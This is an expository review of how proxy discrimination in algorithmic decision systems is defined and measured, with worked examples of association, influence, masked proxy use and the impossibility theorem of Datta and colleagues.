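Tschantz's sickle-cell example is difficult for any definition of a proxy that refers only to the feature and the protected attribute. A model predicts who will get sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, from a test for the gene variant that causes it. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test result correlates with race. Tschantz finds it odd to call the result a proxy for race, however strong the correlation, because it is much more directly connected to the disease than to race.

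The omitted-variable test works well here, because adding race to a model that already has the result of an accurate genetic test should barely change the weight on that result. Tschantz also describes Kraemer and colleagues' definition, which requires the protected attribute to be more strongly associated with the outcome than the proxy is. By this definition, the gene is not a proxy for race, because it is more strongly associated with the anaemia than race is. Lotion is still a proxy for pregnancy, since pregnancy predicts the response to a baby booklet better than lotion does.

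The gene is probably not a proxy under the causal definition either. If ancestry causes both a person's genes and the race that others see in them, the gene is not an effect of race. Even if it were, the definition would not require anyone to label it a proxy.

Under the two-way measure, the gene may also not count as a proxy, but only because carriers are rare. Suppose half of a population belongs to one racial group, a tenth of that group carries the variant, and nobody else does. Then *d* between the variant and race is only about 0.04, and it would be just as low if the variant had no medical importance.

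A perfect proxy can raise the same difficulty. Tschantz imagines a system that uses a gym user's locker room to predict which exit of the building they would like to be picked up from. The room and the person's sex determine each other, so *d* is 1, though the obvious reason to use the room is its location. Datta and colleagues would call this proxy use and rely on the normative judgement to accept it. This is workable, but because their definition does not imply that a proxy is wrongful, people must review some cases that a definition tied to the outcome would have dismissed.

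### Associations that hold only in some places

Every associative definition needs a population, and the choice of population can change whether a quantity counts as a proxy. Suppose that lotion purchases agree with pregnancy 90% of the time in one town and only 10% of the time in another town of the same size. In each town *d* is 0.36, because 90% disagreement is as informative as 90% agreement. When the two towns are combined, purchases agree with pregnancy exactly half of the time, and *d* is 0.

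Tschantz gives a more elaborate case, in which a feature is uncorrelated with the protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A company markets a hiring tool worldwide, but only Americans use it, mostly in Georgia and especially in Atlanta. The population that matters most is presumably the people the tool makes decisions about, but even then, whether the feature counts as a proxy could differ between Georgia and Atlanta.

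Datta and colleagues leave it to the auditor to specify the population. An auditor could check many subpopulations, but the more they check, the more will show an association by chance. The available data may also misrepresent the population. For example, Weerts and colleagues point out that marketing influences who chooses an insurer, so a feature could be a proxy among its customers but not in the country as a whole.

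### Revealing values that an average hides

Even in a single population, a feature can reveal little about most people's protected status but fully reveal it for a few. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst as saying that sometimes only "certain values" of a piece of data are highly correlated with membership of a protected class. Measures such as correlation and *d* average over everyone, so the uninformative values dilute the informative ones.

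Weerts and colleagues found a clear example in Adult, the set of American census records. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. The 22,047 people listed as husbands or wives make up 45% of the data, and all but four have the expected sex. The remaining categories, such as "own child" and "not in family", predict sex much less well, and the counts give a *d* of only about 0.15 for the column as a whole. Weerts and colleagues used a related measure, which was also low, and noticed the pattern from the counts for each value.

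*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that looks for the most revealing value instead of averaging, and a way to adjust flagged features so that they pass. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

The test divides a feature into regions. For a category such as relationship, each value is a region. For a number such as income, each region might hold a tenth of the people, ranked by income. The auditor calculates the protected group's share of the people in each region and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold *T*.

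A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. If *T* were always 0.95, a group that makes up half of the population would have to be 19 times as common in a region, relative to everyone else, as chance would suggest. A group that makes up 3% would have to be about 614 times as common, so hardly any feature would count as a proxy for a small minority. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, B, and lets the threshold vary. B is the probability that a member of the group falls in the region, divided by the same probability for a non-member. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership inside the region are B times the odds in the whole population. If the group's share of the population is π, this gives

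T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, *T* is 0.95 for a group that is half of the population and about 0.37 for a group that is 3% of it.

This test and the two-way measure rank the earlier examples very differently:

| Feature and protected fact | *d* | Highest group share | *T* at B = 19 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotion and pregnancy | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |
| Locker number and sex | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Yes |
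| Relationship and being a woman, in Adult | 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Gene variant and race (invented population) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Yes |

The lotion has the highest *d* and is the only one to pass Sharma's test. It is informative about every customer but never conclusive, while the others are conclusive about at least some people.

Sharma tried the test on synthetic data with 10,000 records, ten regions for numerical features, and a protected group that made up 20% of the population. The threshold was 0.826. One feature became steadily more associated with the group as its value rose. Another had a single pocket where group members were concentrated, and a third had a revealing value that only 1% of records took. Sharma then varied the strength of each association. At a strength of 19, the highest shares were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, so all three features narrowly passed. At a strength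 of 40, the test flagged all three, but most of the averaging measures responded strongly only to the first:

| Feature at strength 40 | Highest group share | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Single pocket | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so two of the three features looked harmless by that measure. Since Sharma designed the features to have local pockets and rare values, the result mainly confirms that the test works as intended. The results on Adult are some evidence that the problem also occurs in real data. There the test singled out "husband" and "wife", and flagged countries of birth such as China, India and Vietnam as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Being born in the United States, though, scored higher on mutual information than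 any of the flagged countries.

The highest of many shares tends to be too high by chance, especially in small regions. In the Adult dataset, for example, all 23 people born in Laos are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small number for a firm conclusion. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the share. Large regions have the opposite problem, since a pocket containing 2% of people can go unnoticed in a region containing 10%.

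Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. These estimates distort the shares. In Sharma's example, a region with a true share of 0.95 appears to have a share of only 0.86. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, but not when the feature under test, such as a zip code, is also used to make the estimate.

The choice of B matters at least as much. With B = 3, Sharma's test flagged low educational attainment in Californian census data as a proxy for belonging to the category "some other race". The group's share was about 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28, but B = 19 would have raised the threshold to about 0.72. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation and suggests that features already accepted as legitimate, such as credit scores, could serve as reference points. A lender could easily choose a standard that its existing features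 meet.

The test also examines one feature at a time, so it would pass all 25 weak signals in the earlier example, even though together they identify pregnancy about 85% of the time. Sharma acknowledges this limit and relies on separate checks for unequal outcomes to deal with combinations.

### Proxies defined by logic

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines proxies using logical deduction rather than probability. The deductions rely on "background knowledge", a set of constraints that every real person satisfies. A feature is a proxy for a protected feature if, in some context, knowing its value makes it possible to deduce the protected feature's value. The context must not mention either feature or be enough on its own to deduce the protected one. At least one person must also fit both the context and the proxy's value,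 since otherwise anything could be deduced from them.

Their example comes from a German data set on credit applicants, in which no single woman had applied for a car loan. From this they derive the rule that a single person applying for a car loan is a man. The purpose of the loan is therefore a proxy for gender among single applicants, even though neither being single nor applying for a car loan determines gender on its own.

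This definition finds revealing subgroups and combinations without a threshold, and like capacity it needs prediction in only one direction. But a single exception defeats a constraint. The Adult dataset lists 19,716 people as husbands and records one of them as a woman. An auditor would have to dismiss that record as an error to conclude that "husband" implies "male". Conversely, the German rule holds in the data but not in general, because single women do take out car loans.

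Background knowledge also causes problems for a common test of bias. The test changes only the protected attribute in a person's file and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose one bank approves applicants who are single, male and want a car loan, while another approves applicants who are single and want a car loan. If the German rule were true, the banks would approve exactly the same real people. But changing "male" to "female" in a successful applicant's file would reverse the first bank's decision and not the second's, so only the first would look biased. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of decision procedures exists whenever the background knowledge allows a proxy.

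## When a system counts as using a proxy

A system uses a proxy only if the proxy is associated with the protected information and also affects what the system does. Association alone is not enough, because a shop can have data that is a perfect proxy for pregnancy and never act on it.

### From possible to probable influence

Datta and colleagues start with a yes-or-no notion of influence. A quantity *x* is influential in a function *f*(*x*, *y*) if changing *x* alone can change the result, meaning that there are values x₁, x₂ and y for which

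f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y)

Researchers in computer security call this "interference", and use it to check whether secret data can affect what an outsider observes.

Interference is a very weak requirement. The invented model from earlier sends the booklet when 2 × lotion + 3 × zinc − 4 × wine is above 4. A customer who buys zinc and no wine scores 5 with lotion and 3 without it, so lotion interferes with the output. Lotion doesn't change the decision for any other customer. It would still interfere if only one customer in a million bought zinc without wine.

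The graded version is a probability. Pick two people at random and run the program on the first. Then run it again on the first person's data, but replace the result of one intermediate computation with the second person's result. The influence of that computation is the probability that the output changes:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr( p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′)) )

Here p₁ is the intermediate computation, p₂ is the rest of the program, and X and X′ are the data of the two people. Suppose 10% of customers buy zinc without wine, and half of all customers buy lotion, independently of their other purchases. Swapping lotion changes the output only if the first customer is in that 10% and exactly one of the two customers buys lotion, so the influence is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

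This measure belongs to a family called quantitative input influence, which *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) introduced to explain automated decisions. In the paper's example, a moving company's hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with being hired. An analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value and finds that the number of women hired doesn't change. Randomising lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. Randomising one input breaks its link with the other, which lets the analyst separate their effects in a way that correlation alone could not.

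An older technique, permutation importance, also shuffles a feature among people, but it measures how much accuracy the model loses rather than how many outputs change. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) treats both measures as instances of one general idea. Counting changed outputs is better for detecting proxy use, because a proxy can determine who gets a loan without making the predictions more accurate.

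The swap can create people who could not exist. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick point out that a classifier for medical records might have to classify pregnant men. A model's behaviour on such records may be arbitrary, since its training data included nothing like them.

Influence also has a maximum, which depends on how common the proxy is. If a yes-or-no computation gives "yes" for a share *q* of people, two random people get different results with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the output can't change more often than that. The maximum is 0.5 when *q* is a half, but only about 0.06 when *q* is 3%. Datta and colleagues used an influence threshold of 0.1 in one experiment. At that threshold, a system would never count as using a perfect yes-or-no proxy for a condition that affects fewer than about 5% of people, even if the proxy decided every case. An auditor who wants to protect small groups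 has to lower the threshold for them.

Finally, inputs can matter together when none of them matters alone. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a classifier that outputs "yes" only for people who are both old and rich. For a young person with a low income, changing only age or only income leaves the output at "no", but changing both makes it "yes". For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the Adult dataset, no swap of any single input could change the classification. They therefore also defined influence for sets of inputs, which the auditor swaps together.

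### Four retailers

Datta and colleagues test the idea of proxy use on four versions of a shop that advertises baby products. Half of the customers are pregnant, and each customer buys one of the four products from the earlier example: vitamins or lotion if she is pregnant, alcohol or camping gear if she is not. The shop also knows each customer's "engagement", which is high if she looks at advertisements and low if she doesn't. High and low engagement are equally likely, whether or not she is pregnant.

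The *explicit use* model identifies pregnant customers from prescriptions at the shop's pharmacy and advertises to them. The *inferred use* model has no prescription records and advertises to buyers of vitamins or lotion. The *no use* model advertises to buyers of vitamins or camping gear. The *masked use* model infers pregnancy from purchases of vitamins and lotion, then advertises to pregnant customers with high engagement and to non-pregnant customers with low engagement.

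| Model | Computation examined | Association with pregnancy | Influence | Pregnant customers sent the advertisement | Others sent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Pregnancy record | 1 | 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred use | Bought vitamins or lotion | 1 | 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| No use | Bought vitamins or camping gear | 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| Masked use | Bought vitamins or lotion | 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

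An auditor can detect explicit use without seeing inside the model by changing only the pregnancy field and checking whether the output changes. This test fails for inferred use because there is no pregnancy field to change. But the auditor can still find the pattern in a record of who was pregnant and who got the advertisement.

Neither approach separates the last two models so easily. Out of 1,000 customers, the masked model treats four groups of 250 as follows:

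| Group | Sent the advertisement? | Looks at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, high engagement | Yes | Yes |
| Pregnant, low engagement | No | – |
| Not pregnant, high engagement | No | – |
| Not pregnant, low engagement | Yes | No |

The shop sends the advertisement to 250 of the 500 pregnant customers and 250 of the 500 others. A test that compares the two rates shows no difference, just as it does for the harmless model. Yet the shop reaches every pregnant customer who would look at the advertisement, and it deliberately wastes the ones it sends to the others.

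The two models differ in their internal computations. The test for vitamins or lotion matches pregnancy perfectly, so its association is 1. Replacing its result with a random customer's changes it half the time. Each change flips the output, whatever the customer's level of engagement, so the influence is 1/2. The harmless model contains an equally influential computation, but its result is unrelated to pregnancy.

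Datta and colleagues use this pair to argue for white-box access. They say only that telling the two models apart from outside is "non-trivial", which is about right. An auditor who looked only at customers with high engagement would see the masked model at once, because it advertises to all the pregnant customers in that group and none of the others. Tramèr and colleagues had already built a tool that searches for subpopulations in which such associations appear. But the auditor needs data on engagement, and a company could mask its choices with a variable that is harder to guess.

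### The definition

To combine the two conditions, Datta and colleagues decompose a program into an intermediate computation, p₁, and the remainder, p₂, which has a blank where p₁ was. Putting p₁ back into the blank restores the original program. For the masked model, p₁ is the test for vitamins or lotion, and p₂ is the decision tree with that test left blank.

A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of Z if some decomposition meets both of these conditions in the chosen population:

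- the association between the result of p₁ and Z is at least ε, so d(p₁(X), Z) ≥ ε
- the influence of p₁ on the output of p₂ is greater than δ, so ι(p₁, p₂) > δ

As printed, the first condition of the definition has *p*, the whole program, where it should have p₁. The paper's detection algorithm measures p₁. The final output of the masked model has no association with pregnancy, so under the printed wording that model would not count as using a proxy, even though it is the case that motivated the definition.

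A single computation has to meet both conditions. Suppose a shop stores a perfect pregnancy score but never consults it, and selects customers by their taste in camping gear. The shop is not using a proxy for pregnancy, because the score does not influence the selection and taste in camping gear is not associated with pregnancy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the definition returns to the strict version, which requires a perfect proxy but accepts any degree of influence above zero.

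If the association threshold ε is 0.5 or less, even the "no use" model counts as using a proxy, because the purchase it uses as input has an association of at least 0.5 with pregnancy.

The definition is based on computations in the program's text because Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they considered natural.

### How proxy use relates to unequal outcomes

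The masked model shows that a system can use a proxy without producing unequal outcomes. But a large enough gap in outcomes always counts as proxy use, whatever produced it, because the whole program is one of its own intermediate computations. Datta and colleagues list the ways to split a small example program into p₁ and p₂, including the split in which p₁ is the entire program and p₂ passes on its result. For that split, the association is between the decision and Z, and the influence is the probability that two random people get different decisions.

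Suppose a shop advertises to 90% of pregnant customers and 10% of the others. The decision to advertise has an association of 0.36 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.5. With ε at 0.1, this is proxy use even if nothing earlier in the program resembles a pregnancy score. Similarly, in the companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult dataset and treated its income predictions as loan decisions. The computations that exceeded their thresholds for gender included the root of the tree, which is the decision itself.

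This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "use". A lender that looked only at repayment histories could cross the threshold because repayment differs between groups, and the witness would be just "the decision". The people judging the case could learn from that witness that there is a gap between groups, but not where it comes from.

Smaller gaps can fall below the threshold, ε. If the shop advertised to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the association would be only about 0.015. Yet those rates would clearly fail the "80% rule" in American employment practice, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of everyone else's, because 40% is only 67% of 60%. With ε at 0.1, the decision itself would not count as a proxy until the gap reached roughly 75% against 25%, so searching for proxy use is a poor substitute for comparing outcomes directly.

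Parts of a program can also be more closely associated with Z than the whole, even when no one intended masking. Datta and colleagues looked for this in the facts of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven. They wrote the promotion rule as a decision tree with one branch for lieutenants and one for captains. The association with race was 0.044 for the whole tree, and 0.051 and 0.060 for the two branches. They argue that this difference shows what the dispute was about. With so few people and such small differences, the example is better treated as an illustration than as a finding.

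Influence can also refer to outcomes for groups instead of individuals. One measure proposed by Datta, Sen and Zick is how much a swap changes the gap between two groups' rates. For the masked model this measure is zero, because the gap is zero both before and after the swap. The measure in the definition of proxy use counts each person whose decision changes, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

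### Influence inside the model and effects in the world

The swap holds all of a person's other data fixed. In reality, changing one fact about a person often changes others, and the changes can offset each other. Tschantz considers a model that adds two features, P + X₁, in a population where P causes X₁ to equal −P. Raising P from 0 to 1 while X₁ stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so P is influential. But nobody in the population has P = 1 and X₁ = 0, and the model outputs 0 for everyone in it.

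Suppose a lender's model subtracts ten points for living in a certain neighbourhood and adds ten for completing a budgeting course, which every resident of that neighbourhood takes and nobody else does. If the neighbourhood predicts race, the penalty is a proxy with influence inside the model, even though the two adjustments cancel out and everyone ends up with the same score.

Kilbertus and colleagues would not call this proxy discrimination. They measure what Tschantz calls the *total effect* by setting P to some value, letting everything that depends on P adjust, and checking whether the distribution of outputs changes, which it doesn't here. Their verdict seems to better describe how the lender treats its present applicants, but the influence measure reveals a penalty that would start to hurt people as soon as the course closed.

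The two notions can also disagree in the opposite direction. In Tschantz's second example, the model uses only X₁, and P sets the value of X₁. For example, a lender might ignore the neighbourhood but use house prices, in a city where the neighbourhood determines the price. The neighbourhood then has a total effect but no influence inside the model. The definition of proxy use handles this case fairly well, since the house price carries the same information and is itself a candidate witness, so the definition identifies the house price as the proxy instead of the neighbourhood.

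The masked retailer has no total effect either, although nothing in a customer's data adjusts. Setting the pregnancy prediction to "yes" for all customers would send the advertisement to the half with high engagement, and setting it to "no" would send it to the other half. The total effect is zero because it compares only the overall rates, and the prediction changes *which* customers receive the advertisement but not how many.

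### Whether masked use harms anyone

One answer is that it does, because the two groups are equal only in the rate at which the shop sends them advertisements. Half of the pregnant customers see one, and none of the others do. This difference hardly matters for diapers, but in the companion paper the masked model belongs to a bank that infers race from zip codes and hides this by offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing. With the retailer's numbers, the bank would make offers to half of its white applicants and half of its Black applicants, but the offers would reach every white applicant who wanted a loan and no Black applicant who wanted one.

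*This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) makes the same objection to equal rates in general. Its example is an advertiser that picks white users who are interested or qualified, but minority users who are uninterested, unqualified or too poor to buy. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists deliberately doing business with the "wrong" members of a protected group as a discriminatory practice, and proposes that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. The masked bank fails that standard if two eager borrowers who differ only in race count as similar. But someone must first decide who is similar to whom, and for baby products, pregnancy is arguably a relevant difference.

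Measuring a better outcome would expose some masking. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes fairness measures for advertising that compare how often each group clicks on the advertisements it receives, rather than how often it receives them. The retailer that uses masking would fail such a test because nobody in one of the groups ever looks at the advertisements.

The opposite answer is that there is no victim if the outcomes that matter are equal. Some of the legal scholars and computer scientists whom Tschantz surveys object to proxies because proxies reproduce the unequal results that discrimination law is meant to prevent. That objection doesn't apply when the results are equal. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy is to bring cases only when the "bottom line" of a selection process is also unequal, although private plaintiffs can sue without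 showing this. In the retailer's case, a customer who isn't pregnant loses very little by missing an advertisement for diapers.

Tschantz's discussion of randomness suggests a purer case for this side. Suppose the shop ignored engagement and tossed a coin for each customer, advertising to pregnant customers on heads and to the others on tails. With the coin held fixed, the pregnancy prediction still changes the output. But every customer has an even chance of getting the advertisement, and those who look at advertisements have an even chance of seeing it. It is hard to see what anyone could object to, except that the shop worked out who was pregnant. The bank is different because it chose a mask that determines who benefits.

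Others whom Tschantz surveys care more about the process than the result. They hold that an employer or insurer must not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly, even if the results are equal. This view fits privacy better than the argument from results does. A pregnant customer of the masked retailer may be no worse off than anyone else and still object that the shop acted on something she had not told it. The case against the bank, by contrast, rests mostly on the loans that Black applicants did not get.

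## Why the verdict depends on how the program is written

The masked retailer and the harmless one are hard to tell apart by their advertisements but easy by their code, so Datta and colleagues defined proxy use in terms of a program's text. As a result, two programs that make the same decision about every customer can get different verdicts. The researchers accepted this drawback because they had proved that no definition based only on what a model computes can have four properties they wanted.

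### Cutting a program in two

The definition of proxy use relies on decomposition, which splits a program into a part, p₁, and the remainder, p₂, which has a blank U in place of p₁. An auditor can cut out only parts that appear in the program's text.

A program that outputs 1 if x + y ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise has eight parts: the whole program, the comparison, the sum x + y, the variables x and y, the 0 in the comparison, and the two possible outputs. If an auditor cuts out the sum, p₁ is "x + y" and p₂ is "output 1 if U ≤ 0, otherwise 0". The auditor cannot cut out x + 2y, because the program never computes it. But x + 2y would be a part of an equivalent program that computes x + 2y and then subtracts y.

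When the same expression occurs several times, the auditor may cut out any selection of its occurrences.

### Four properties that seem reasonable

Suppose that the verdict could depend only on the function a model computes, its inputs and the population. Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use should then have:

- *Explicit use*: if the protected information Z is an input, and changing it alone can change the output, the model uses Z.
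- *Preprocessing*: if a model uses Z, it still does after somebody replaces one of its inputs with a calculation from the other inputs that always gives the same value.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- *Independence*: if the inputs, taken together, reveal nothing about Z, the model does not use Z.

The preprocessing property expresses the main idea behind restricting proxies. A shop that infers pregnancy from purchases without error should get the same verdict as a shop that reads it from a pharmacy record. Under the dummy property, a model does not violate the restriction just by receiving information that it never uses.

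### The proof that they conflict

Let X and Z be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y = X xor Z, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the shop, Z could be 1 for pregnant customers, X could be 1 for customers with an odd loyalty-card number, and Y could be a flag left over from an old database.

| X (odd card number) | Z (pregnant) | Y = X xor Z | Y xor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
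| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any one of X, Y and Z reveals nothing about either of the others, but any two determine the third. The proof changes one model into another in small steps:

1. A model takes Y and Z and outputs Y xor Z. Changing Z alone always flips the output, so by Explicit use the model uses Z.
2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By Dummy, the model still uses Z.
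3. Y always equals X xor Z, so replace the input Y with that calculation. By Preprocessing, the model still uses Z. Its output is now (X xor Z) xor Z, which equals X because the two operations with Z cancel.
4. The model now ignores Z, so remove Z from its inputs. By Dummy, a model that takes X and outputs X uses Z.
5. X is independent of Z, so by Independence this model does not use Z, which contradicts step 4.

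The first model sends a booklet when exactly one of the flag and the pregnancy record is 1. The last model sends it to customers with odd card numbers. As the table shows, both models send it to the same customers.

### Which property to give up

The proof still works if Preprocessing only allows replacing the protected fact with a prediction of it, which is the case the argument for Preprocessing addressed. Step 3 replaces Y, which by itself reveals nothing about pregnancy, but it could replace Z instead, because Z always equals X xor Y. The output then becomes Y xor (X xor Y), which is again X, and Y is now the ignored input.

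Anyone who wants to condemn the masked retailer under a definition based only on the function and the probabilities must keep Explicit use. The first model has the same form as the masked retailer, with the flag in place of engagement, so such a definition has to treat the two alike. Someone who judges systems by their results might still give up Explicit use, because the first model uses pregnancy only as a key for decoding the flag and sends booklets to pregnant customers and others at the same rate.

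Without Preprocessing, an operator could sometimes avoid a finding by replacing a record with a perfect prediction of it. Without Dummy, a verdict could depend on information that the system has but ignores, which blurs the distinction between having information and using it. Giving up Independence is the least attractive choice, because the verdict could then go against a system that has no information about pregnancy.

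Datta and colleagues instead gave up the assumption that the verdict depends only on the function.

### The same properties for program text

The revised properties refer to the program's text. Explicit use now applies to any influential input that is a proxy for Z. Under Preprocessing, a program with proxy use still has it after someone replaces an input with code that always computes the same value. Dummy now covers only inputs that do not appear in the text, and Independence is unchanged.

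Explicit use and Preprocessing are enough to derive the strict definition of proxy use, which requires a perfect proxy with some influence. For example, suppose a program reads a pregnancy record and the customer's engagement, and advertises when both are "yes" or both are "no". The record is a proxy and influences the output, so the program has proxy use by Explicit use. Replacing the record with "bought vitamins or lotion" gives the masked retailer, which also has proxy use, by Preprocessing. The same argument works for any program that contains an influential perfect proxy. If the proxy is replaced with an input that holds its result, the program has proxy use by Explicit use, and it still has proxy use by Preprocessing when the proxy is put back.

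The contradiction no longer arises, because step 4 fails. After step 3 the text reads "(X xor Z) xor Z", which still mentions Z, so Z cannot be removed under the new version of Dummy. If an auditor cuts out only the last Z, changing the value that fills the blank can flip the output, and the program has proxy use. The program "X" computes the same function but has no proxy use.

This derivation supports the definition less than it might seem to, because Explicit use and Preprocessing come close to restating the definition and don't determine where to set the thresholds for imperfect proxies. The impossibility proof is the stronger argument, but it shows only that no definition can have every desired property, not that dependence on the program's text is the best compromise.

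### Three ways to write a harmless program

The "no use" retailer illustrates the drawback of a verdict that depends on how the program is written. Its pregnant customers buy either vitamins or lotion, and its other customers buy either camping gear or alcohol. The retailer advertises to everyone who bought vitamins or camping gear.

A programmer could write this rule in at least three ways. The first program uses a single test to check whether the customer bought vitamins or camping gear. The second checks for vitamins and, if she didn't buy them, checks for camping gear. The third starts by checking whether she bought vitamins or lotion. If she did, it advertises only if the product was vitamins. Otherwise, it advertises only if the product was camping gear.

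| Program | Test examined | Association with pregnancy | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | Vitamins or camping gear? | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vitamins first | Vitamins? | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Pregnancy products first | Vitamins or lotion? | 1 | 0.25 |

In the second program, knowing the answer about vitamins leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about pregnancy, and knowing whether a customer is pregnant leaves 0.5 bits about the answer. The joint entropy is 1.5 bits, so the association is 1 − (0.69 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.21. We find the influence by replacing each customer's answer with that of a random customer. A vitamin buyer loses the advertisement three times in four, and buyers of lotion and alcohol each gain it one time in four. A buyer of camping gear gets it either way. The influence is (3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 5/16, or about 0.31.

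If the association threshold ε is 0.5 or lower, all three programs count as using a proxy, because they all contain the purchase itself. If ε is above 0.5 and the influence threshold δ is below 0.25, only the third does. If an auditor ignored raw inputs, examined only the tests, and set both thresholds at 0.1, only the second and third programs would count as using a proxy.

The third program's inference makes no difference to any customer, though one could still defend the verdict because the program infers who is pregnant and then branches on the answer. The people who make the normative judgement could excuse the program if they looked beyond the witness, which is a perfect proxy with real influence.

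The verdict can depend on the order in which somebody listed the products, even if nobody intends it to. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the companion paper on discrimination, converted categories into numbers before training its models. Suppose the shop does the same and trains a decision tree, which can only test whether the product number is at or below some cut-off. If vitamins and camping gear are products 1 and 2, the tree only needs to test whether the number is 2 or lower, and the result has no association with pregnancy. But if vitamins and lotion are products 1 and 2 and camping gear is product 3, the right decisions for products 1 to 4 are yes, no, yes and no. Any tree that gets them all right must at some point test whether the number is 2 or lower, and the result now identifies pregnant customers perfectly. In a tree with the minimum of three tests,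 this test has an influence of 0.25.

### Hiding a proxy

Rewriting a program can also conceal a proxy. The masked retailer advertises to pregnant customers with high engagement and to other customers with low engagement. Suppose it numbers vitamins 1, lotion 3, camping gear 2 and alcohol 4. The program adds 1 to the product number if engagement is high and advertises if the total is even.

This program makes the same decisions as the original masked model, but no part of it computes pregnancy. The total has an association of 0.08 with pregnancy, and the decision has none. The product number has an association of 0.5, but so does the purchase in the harmless program. We can therefore no longer choose an ε that flags the masked retailer without also flagging the harmless one, even though distinguishing these two retailers was the original reason for looking inside programs.

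*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* acknowledges that an intentional adversary can subvert this kind of decomposition, so Datta and colleagues assume that the operator is not trying to evade the audit. The assumption is reasonable for a bank checking its own models. Ordinary training is not designed to conceal anything, so it is unlikely to produce something like the even-number trick deliberately. But an unlucky numbering of products could have the same effect even if the operator is honest. An auditor could retrain the model with several numberings and compare the results, though most of the audited models would not be the one in use.

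### Treating rearranged programs as equal

Datta and colleagues remove some of the dependence on wording by letting their software rearrange sums. Read literally, a program that computes (x₁ + x₂) + x₃ contains x₁ + x₂ as a part, but not x₁ + x₃. Their software considers both, so the order of addition does not matter. They describe this as a partial solution. It can't be made complete, because a definition that treated all programs that compute the same function as equal would depend only on that function and, by the theorem, would have to lack one of the four properties.

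For linear regression, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) removes the dependence on how the program is written. Any sum that takes a fraction, from none to all, of each weighted input counts as a part of the model, so the verdict depends on the weights and not on how the program groups them.

A linear version of the coin example shows that the definition of Yeom and colleagues does not satisfy Preprocessing. Let X and Z be independent quantities with the same variance, and let Y = X + Z. The model Y − Z contains the part −Z, which is perfectly correlated with Z and as variable as the output, so the model has proxy use. Replacing Y with X + Z leaves a model that outputs X and has no proxy use. Failing Preprocessing seems a minor drawback for a linear model, whose weights anyone can read, but most models have no such standard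 form.

### Judging a decision by its explanations

Sonna and Grastien's logical approach can be used to distinguish the two retailers without reading either program. They define an explanation as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision. In the version that takes background knowledge into account, the guarantee only has to hold for people who could exist. An explanation is biased if it mentions the protected attribute, or if everyone it fits has the same protected status. A decision procedure is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation of its decision is biased.

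In the harmless shop, one explanation for advertising to a vitamin buyer is that she bought neither lotion nor alcohol. Every customer who fits this explanation gets the advertisement, including buyers of camping gear, so it covers both pregnant customers and others. Similar explanations exist for every other customer, so the shop passes however it writes its program. In the masked shop, any explanation for advertising to a highly engaged vitamin buyer must include her engagement. Among highly engaged customers, only pregnant ones get the advertisement, so every explanation fits only pregnant customers and the shop fails.

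The theorem implies that this definition also lacks one of the four properties, and the coin example shows that it lacks Dummy. If the auditor's data contain only Y and Z, every explanation of the output Y xor Z must include Z, so the model counts as biased. Adding X, which the model doesn't use, makes an unbiased explanation possible because X alone always predicts the output. The verdict therefore depends on which facts about people the auditor includes.

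The definition also works less well with real data than in this tidy example, because it has no thresholds and a few exceptions can change the verdict. If, at both levels of engagement, a few customers who were not pregnant bought vitamins and a few pregnant customers bought camping gear, the masked shop would pass.

### Replacing the text with a causal graph

The total-effect test of Kilbertus and colleagues does not depend on program text. A model passes if, for any two values p and p′ of a proxy P,

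Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

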